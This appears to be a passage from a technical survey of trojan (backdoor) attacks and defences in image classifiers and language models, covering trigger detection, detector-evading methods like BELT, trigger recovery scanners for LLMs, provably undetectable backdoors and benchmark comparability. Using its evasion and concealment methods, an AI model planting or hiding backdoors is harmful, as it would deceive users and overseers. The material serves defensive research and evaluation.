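STRIP, another 2019 method, checks each input while the model is in use. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, summarise how it works. The defender overlays the incoming image with several clean images and submits each mixture to the model. If the incoming image is clean, the predictions vary from one mixture to the next. A strong trigger survives the mixing, so the model keeps predicting the target class. The defender measures this with entropy,

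H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes

where p is the probability that the model gives to a class. Low average entropy across the mixtures suggests a trigger.

The defender needs some clean images, the model's probabilities and several extra queries for each input. The check can't clear a model before deployment, because it detects a trojan only when somebody submits an input containing the trigger. But a flagged image gives the defender an example of the trigger. The check assumes that the trigger still works after mixing. An input-specific trigger may fail because the attacker prepared it for the original image, not the mixture. A source-specific trigger may also fail if the mixture no longer looks like the source class.

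### Other patterns can activate the same trojan

Many defences aim to find the trigger and train the model to ignore it. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this can leave the trojan in place, because other patterns activate it too. They trojaned image classifiers with four triggers: a corner patch, a blended picture, a warp and an input-aware trigger. They then measured how each trigger shifted the network's internal features. If μ_clean and μ_trig are the average features without and with the trigger, the direction of the shift is

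d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) ÷ ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Starting from a clean image, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels to maximise

−L(F(x), t) + β φ(x) · d

The first term rewards the target class t. The second, weighted by β, rewards moving the features φ(x) in the same direction as the original trigger did. In the main tests, each colour value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255. The result is a separate pattern for each image, which need not look like the original trigger.

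The researchers then repaired the networks with two existing defences. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean network. The table shows attack success after repair on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

| Trigger used to install the trojan | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
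|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The paper's introduction says the alternatives succeed more than 90% of the time after defences, but none of these figures is that high. They still show that a network can be vulnerable to other patterns even when the original trigger has a low success rate.

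It is less clear whether those patterns exploit the trojan, because changes of 32 levels are large enough that the patterns may just be ordinary adversarial examples. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean networks, where they did no better than chance, but their published tables don't include the new search on clean networks, so nobody can tell how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the trojan. A standard adversarial attack with no information about the trigger's direction also reached the target class on 93.6% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images before any repair.

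The search also requires much more access than using a sticker does, because the attacker needs the repaired network's weights and has to compute a pattern for each image and edit the file. The two face networks in the *Neural Cleanse* tests are better evidence that a trojan can have a second, practical trigger, since a single small patch worked on almost every image.

### Making near-copies of the trigger fail

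An attacker can also train the network to ignore patterns that resemble the trigger. BELT does this with two sets of poisoned examples. The first set has the complete trigger and the target label. The second has the trigger with 20% hidden and keeps the correct labels, much like the training examples with the wrong warp in WaNet. An attacker who only supplies data can use BELT, and one who controls training can add a loss term that further separates the network's internal representations of the two sets.

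Qiu and colleagues measure the effect with a score they call exclusivity:

exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ ÷ ‖δ_b‖)^(r√N)

Here δ_max is the largest distortion of the trigger that still activates the trojan, δ_b is the largest distortion possible, r is the range of pixel values and N is the number of pixels in the trigger. A score of 0% means even extremely distorted triggers activate the trojan, and a score near 100% means only the exact trigger does.

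For a 6 × 6 patch on CIFAR-10, exclusivity rose from 0% to 84.6% with poisoned data alone and to 87.1% with control of training. The attack still succeeded at least 99.98% of the time, and clean accuracy didn't fall. The *Neural Cleanse* index stayed below 2 on every network tested, and STRIP could no longer separate triggered images from clean ones. For another detector, trained on thousands of clean and trojaned networks, the chance of ranking a trojaned network as more suspicious than a clean one fell from 95.6% to about 76–78%.

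The exclusivity score makes the change look larger than it was. The largest distortion that still activated the trojan fell 14%, from 7.76 to 6.68, but the exponent in the formula turns this into a rise in the score from 0% to 84.6%. BELT therefore evades these detectors without removing every alternative trigger. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who only supplies data may leave poisoned examples with unusual activations, which a defender with the training set could look for.

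### Recovering triggers from language models

A defender can't practically try every possible trigger for a language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. Searches guided by the model's output often find a string that produces the payload but isn't the trigger the attacker planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a 2023 public competition that gave teams the payloads and asked for the triggers. Finding strings that produced the payloads was much easier than recovering the planted triggers, for which the best teams scored only about 0.16 out of 1, roughly the same as a baseline that guessed similar sentences at random.

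*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that extracts poisoned training examples from the model, which avoids a blind search for the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, extra training or any knowledge of the trigger or payload.

1. The defender gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Trojaned models often reproduce whole poisoned examples this way.
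2. The scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.

The score combines three signs of a trigger: the trigger's tokens receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, the model's next-word probabilities become more concentrated, and its output differs strongly from its normal output. The probabilities concentrate most when the payload is a fixed sentence. The effect is weaker for insecure code because it can take many forms.

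*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output trojan (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. AI News reports that the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models with trojans that produce insecure code.

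The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random pieces of a five-token trigger, a single token activated the smallest model's trojan about half the time. A model from the Phi family responded less often to incomplete triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different words could activate trojans in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker can train the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, as BELT does for images. In some of the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, safety training had the same effect by accident.

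The method also assumes that the model learned a fixed trigger through supervised fine-tuning and memorised the examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a trojan they trained themselves. They instead take a public model they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy shouldn't learn the trojan. The defender then looks for other prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

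This method gives the defender a list of suspicious topics, not a working trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most related to the trojan come first. The rankings for eight trojaned models scored 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. The lowest score was for a fixed-string trigger, the kind the Microsoft scanner was designed for. The researchers had deliberately included a few trigger-related groups, so these scores don't show how well the method works without them.

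Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the payload and tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple test trojans but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, so the defender must be able to train the model.

A defender with the weights can also watch for the trojan at run time without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests in which simple classifiers, given a model's activations, ranked triggered inputs above clean ones more than 99% of the time. Those tests used trojans that researchers had installed, which may be easier to detect than an attacker's.

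### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some trojans are undetectable, as long as certain cryptographic problems are hard. "Undetectable" here means that no test with a realistic amount of computing power can distinguish a trojaned model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. A defender whose search fails may therefore not be able to succeed with a better method.

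The first result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier, but only against a defender limited to queries. The attacker adds a component that changes the answer if small details of the input contain a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. A defender without the key can't find a single input on which the clean and trojaned models differ, even if they can query both. This assumes only that digital signatures are secure, a standard assumption in cryptography. However, a defender who can read the model may notice the component that checks the signatures.

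The second result holds even if the defender has all the weights and the training data. It covers much simpler models, mainly random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer of cosine functions with fixed random weights and a trained output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction. These weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone else, but moving an input slightly in the secret direction reverses the sign of the features, which changes the answer. Spotting the difference would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers have linked to hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different assumption, for networks with one random hidden layer of a more common type. Neither proof covers deep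 networks trained in the usual way.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend the stronger guarantee to general neural networks. They assume the attacker obfuscates the network before release, using a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. This technique is far too slow for large models, and a user might refuse an obfuscated model.

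A defender may still be able to disable a trojan without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers follow a known mathematical form. For example, if the correct answer f(x) is a linear function with f(0) = 0, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user can pick r at random and query the model at x + r and r, so the model never receives the attacker's input x. Image recognition and language don't follow such simple formulas, so the defence doesn't directly apply to the models that most trojan attacks target.

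## Can the accuracy and attack success reported for different attacks be compared?

The table gives one main result for each of twelve attacks. The accuracy column lists the trojaned model first and a clean model second.

| Attack | Knowledge | Access | What the attacker injects | Trigger | Clean accuracy, trojaned / clean | Attack success, and what it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, road signs | architecture and all data | trains the model | mislabelled copies of images | yellow square | 89.3% / 90.0% | 90.3% of stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
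| Nguyen and Tran, CIFAR-10 | architecture and all data | trains the model | warped images, a third of them mislabelled | slight warp | 94.2% / not reported | 99.6% of images |
| Salem and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | architecture and all data | trains and runs the model | dropout on one neuron | none (chance) | about 0.2 points lower | 92% of images, if any of 2,500 queries works |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, federated CIFAR-10 | the shared model | one participant, one round | one scaled-up update | certain cars | no loss | almost 100%, on altered copies of three photographs |
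| Chen and colleagues, faces | neither model nor training set | adds data | 57 mislabelled images | purple sunglasses | 97.5–98.0% / 97.8% | about 90% of images, with confidence above 85% |
| Zeng, Pan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | target-class and public images | adds data | 25 correctly labelled images | faint optimised pattern | 95.2% / 95.6% | 97.4% of images |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues, faces | all weights, no training data | retrains a finished model | reconstructed images | optimised patch | 75.4% / 78.0% | 95.5% of known faces, 100% of strangers |
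| Hong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | all weights, 50–250 samples | edits the model | new weights | various patterns | 92% / 92% | 100% of images |
| Wang, Tang and colleagues, images | part of the weights, predicted labels | flips bits in memory | 48 bit flips on average | optimised pattern | 3.1 points lower | 89.9% of images |
| Souly and colleagues, language models | nothing about the model | adds web text | 250 documents | fixed string | not applicable | perplexity rises by more than 200 |
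| Hu and colleagues, 4B agent | nothing about the model | adds web text | about 500,000 documents | ordinary file path | about as capable as a clean model | 92.7% of prompts, if any of 32 answers works |
| Syros and colleagues, 4B agent | all weights, the victim's harness | fine-tunes and publishes a model | 1,200 coding sessions | rare string in a file | 40.9% / 42.9% on a coding benchmark | 96.2% of runs in which the agent met the trigger |

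Nearly all the success rates are around 90% or higher, but they come from such different tests that they can't be used to rank the attacks.

### What each success rate counts

Attacks on the road-sign network and on Chen and colleagues' face recogniser both succeed about 90% of the time. But the road-sign network has three classes and the face recogniser has 1,283, and Chen and colleagues counted only successes with a confidence above 85%. The success rate for the face recogniser also depends heavily on the choice of glasses.

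Salem and colleagues report 92% attack success for their dropout trojan, and Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their agent trojan, but both let the attacker try repeatedly. With one attempt, the dropout trojan activates about once in a thousand queries, and the agent trojan works in 50.9% of answers.

When calculating the attack success rate, Syros and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. Including those runs would lower the rate in one test from about 94% to 85%, which is closer to what an attacker could expect after planting the trigger.

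Souly and colleagues' result isn't a percentage at all. If pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th of n tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 200 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. A large rise in perplexity shows that the trigger produces gibberish, but it doesn't measure the share of prompts on which the trigger works.

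When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Clean models sometimes comply too, so the success rate should be compared with the compliance rate for the same requests without the trigger. The success rate alone can also make a harmful trojan look weak. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* cites a finding from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for language models, that trojans with low success rates can still greatly increase compliance. For example, a trigger that raises compliance from 5% to 30% has a success rate of only 30% but makes harmful answers six times as common.

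### Results from favourable settings

Many papers report results only for conditions that suit the attack. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of shared training in which organisations hold different information about the same people. For example, an insurer might train a model to assess applicants using data from a hospital and a maker of fitness trackers. Only the insurer knows what the model predicts. The attacker is one of the other organisations and can alter what it sends during training and use.

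Zhao and colleagues reviewed eleven versions of attacks, all of which need information that such a company wouldn't normally have, like an example from the target class or the model's output probabilities. They conclude that none is feasible under a realistic threat model. Even with the extra information, some attacks with near-perfect published success rates were practically useless on realistic datasets.

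### Eight attacks under the same conditions

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran eight attacks on image classifiers with the same datasets and trigger sizes. They kept the loss of clean accuracy below 3 points, made ten trojaned models for each setting and tested each on 100 triggered images. In the table, "faint" triggers are 80% transparent and "solid" triggers are opaque. The ImageNet tests used only ten classes.

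| Attack | CIFAR-10, faint 3 × 3 | CIFAR-100, faint 3 × 3 | ImageNet, solid 3 × 3 | ImageNet, faint 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 72.4% | 64.5% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| Patch optimised for chosen neurons (2018) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Reflection of another image | 52.1% | 42.8% | 94.6% | 11.2% |
| Patch in random positions | 11.5% | 23.4% | 82.8% | 11.4% |
| Latent backdoor | 100% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
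| Added network (TrojanNet) | 10.3% | 1.0% | 100% | – |
| Trigger hidden in the features | 74.3% | 67.9% | 82.6% | 12.0% |
| Trigger and model optimised together | 100% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

TrojanNet had the highest success rate with a solid trigger and the lowest with a faint one, because its added network has to recognise the exact pattern. With the faint trigger on ImageNet, six attacks did little better than the 10% expected from guessing, while joint optimisation still reached 96.6%. Tests with only solid triggers would not have shown this difference.

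The shape of the trigger also changed how the attacks ranked. When Pang and colleagues scattered the nine trigger pixels at random instead of putting them in a square, attack success rose from 72.4% to 97.6% for *BadNets* and fell from 100% to 94.5% for joint optimisation.

Details of the training code also affected the results. *BadNets* reached 72.4% when every training batch included triggered images, 59.3% when the researchers mixed these images into the whole dataset, and 21.6% when they instead gave the triggered images a small weight in the loss. Two papers could therefore use the same attack as a baseline and get very different results. *TrojanZoo* itself reports 52.1% for the reflection attack in one table and 79.2% in others, for what appears to be the same setting.

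Fine-tuning all the layers reduced the attack success rate of *BadNets* to 30.4% but that of the latent backdoor only to 95.3%. In Yao and colleagues' own face test, retraining earlier layers had removed the latent backdoor completely, possibly because Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on the original dataset, which changes the network less. When Pang and colleagues moved models from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, *BadNets* had the highest success rate, at 77.0%, and the latent backdoor fell to 10.0%. They suggest that stronger attacks fit the original data too closely.

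### How the amount of poison affects comparisons

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four image datasets and four architectures, with between 0.1% and 10% of the data poisoned. It made 11,492 attack-defence comparisons.

Without a defence, attacks usually succeeded more often as the amount of poison increased. Against defences that fine-tune the model on clean images, success first rose with the amount of poison and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues think this is because heavily poisoned models fit clean data less well, so fine-tuning changes their weights more. Another defence, which looks for examples that a network learns unusually quickly, set aside 500 suspicious images when tested against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. None of these images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all were at 10%.

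Attack success also varied between repeated runs, partly because the attacker usually picks the images to poison at random. The choice of images mattered more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%. A single run is therefore least reliable for attacks that poison few images.

*BackdoorBench* combines two effects of a defence into one score, with both falls written as fractions:

score = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

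In this score, a rise in attack success or clean accuracy counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy by 4 points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.93. But if an attack succeeds only 30% of the time before the defence is applied, no defence can score more than 0.65 against it. A weak attack can therefore look hard to remove unless the paper also gives its original success rate.

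Using the same software doesn't remove every obstacle to comparing attacks. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) ran 122,236 experiments with a modified version of *BackdoorBench* but left out one attack, LIRA, because it performed poorly in early tests. Readers therefore can't tell from the main results whether LIRA is weak or just needed different settings.

### Clean-label attacks on standardised tests

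*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated the original tests of several poisoning attacks, then ran the attacks under the same rules. Two of the attacks were trojans: the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues.

| Test | Turner and colleagues' attack | Saha and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
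| Recreated original set-up, CIFAR-10 | 86% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, training from scratch | 1.00% | 2.67% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a known network | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning an unknown network | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, training from scratch | 0% | 0% |

The common rules limited changes to 8 levels out of 255 in each colour value, half the limit in the recreated tests of these two attacks. The trigger was 5 × 5 pixels, and the victim flipped and cropped the training images. The attacker could alter 500 images when the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, and 25 out of 2,500 when the victim fine-tuned an existing network. Most results are averages over 100 trials with randomly chosen classes. In each trial, the researchers retrained the network and tried to make it misclassify one image, so these rates mostly measure success across networks, not across many images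 given to one network.

The sharp falls show how much the original results depended on their settings, but they don't show that the attacks are useless. The standard test doesn't seem to allow the four-corner trigger that Turner and colleagues used to withstand flipping and cropping, and training from scratch differs from the original setting of Saha and colleagues' attack.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the poisoning rate alone is not enough to describe the attacker's budget. When they kept the rate at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, attack success changed too, with no consistent pattern across attacks.

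### More recent attacks on four datasets

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran ten attacks on four image datasets, mainly to measure the traces the attacks leave. The table gives the success of four of these attacks on ResNet-18 networks with 0.3% of the training data poisoned. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
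|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Blended pattern | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| Patch designed to evade defences | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| *Narcissus* | 98.9% | 33.1% | 99.0% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, all four attacks look almost equally effective, but the results on the other datasets are very different. The number of classes doesn't explain the difference, since Imagenette has the same number as CIFAR-10. Poisoning more of the data didn't always help. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the patch designed to evade defences succeeded only 30.1% of the time.

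Tajalli and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the attacks, because the attacks assume different kinds of access. They also point out that an attack may leave few traces only because it failed to install a working trojan.

### What 183 defence papers tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 181 papers on defences from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added two influential defences published elsewhere. Defence papers also determine which attacks researchers use as standard tests.

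More than 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, although the conclusion makes the much stronger claim that 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 20% used the full ImageNet dataset with 1,000 classes. Most papers tested dirty-label attacks with visible triggers, and the five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, and another 33% work during training. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, but the introduction says papers almost never do this.

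Reporting was also incomplete. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences gave attack success rates, but only 48% at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences gave clean accuracy. Nine of the 183 papers measured how well the attack was hidden, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

Abad and colleagues then tested 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers) against five attacks, using three datasets, four architectures and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. The table shows average attack success on ResNet-18 with no defence. AdvDoor uses one adversarial pattern for all images.

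| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 99.9% | 97.4% | 79.7% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 51.2% | 84.7% |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 56.4% | 47.9% | 49.0% |
| *Narcissus* | 0.1% | 84.0% | 0.7% |
| AdvDoor | 5.9% | 99.2% | 0.02% |

AdvDoor had the highest success rate on CIFAR-100 and the lowest on ImageNet. *Narcissus* was at a disadvantage on ImageNet because it can only alter images in the target class, which makes up 0.1% of the data.

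These results differ greatly from the 2026 ones, even though three researchers worked on both papers. On CIFAR-100 with the same type of network, the blended pattern scored 51.2% here but at least 88.6% in the later paper, and the warp scored 47.9% here but at least 91.7%. The amount of poison doesn't explain the gap, because the later paper got 88.6% and 91.7% with only 0.3% of the data poisoned. The accuracy figures also look odd, because the clean ResNet-18 was 57.7% accurate on ImageNet, while the trojaned ones were 63.8% to 65.2%. A trojan is unlikely to improve a network this much, so the clean network probably had different or shorter training.

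The best defence changed with the dataset. NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100 but reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%. MetaSift, which tries to pick out clean training data, kept accuracy on ImageNet at about 71% and attack success below 1%, but on CIFAR-100 it cut accuracy to about 12%. Over ten runs on CIFAR-100, one attack's success rate varied widely against more than half of the defences. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they are.

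Their 11 recommendations include publishing the code, testing on varied datasets and architectures, using both old and new attacks, repeating runs and reporting how much the results vary. They also want researchers to measure running time and the effect of a defence on clean models. They propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would use, so that researchers repeat fewer experiments.

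### What a paper should report

Most of these recommendations concern defences, but the same problems affect papers on attacks. To make a threat model and its results comparable, a paper should report at least the following:

- the attacker's goal, including the source and target classes and how the researchers chose them;
- what the attacker knows about the architecture, weights, training data, training settings and defence, and what the attacker can change;
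- the number of poisoned examples, their share of the whole dataset and of the target class, and who labels them;
- the trigger's size and strength in training and in use, and what the attacker must control to use it;
- the clean accuracy of the trojaned model and of a clean model trained in the same way;
- which inputs or runs the success rate includes, how many attempts each one allows, and how often the payload appears without the trigger and in a clean model with it;
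- what the victim does to the data or model, such as cropping images or fine-tuning;
- the variation between repeated runs, and the settings in which the attack failed.
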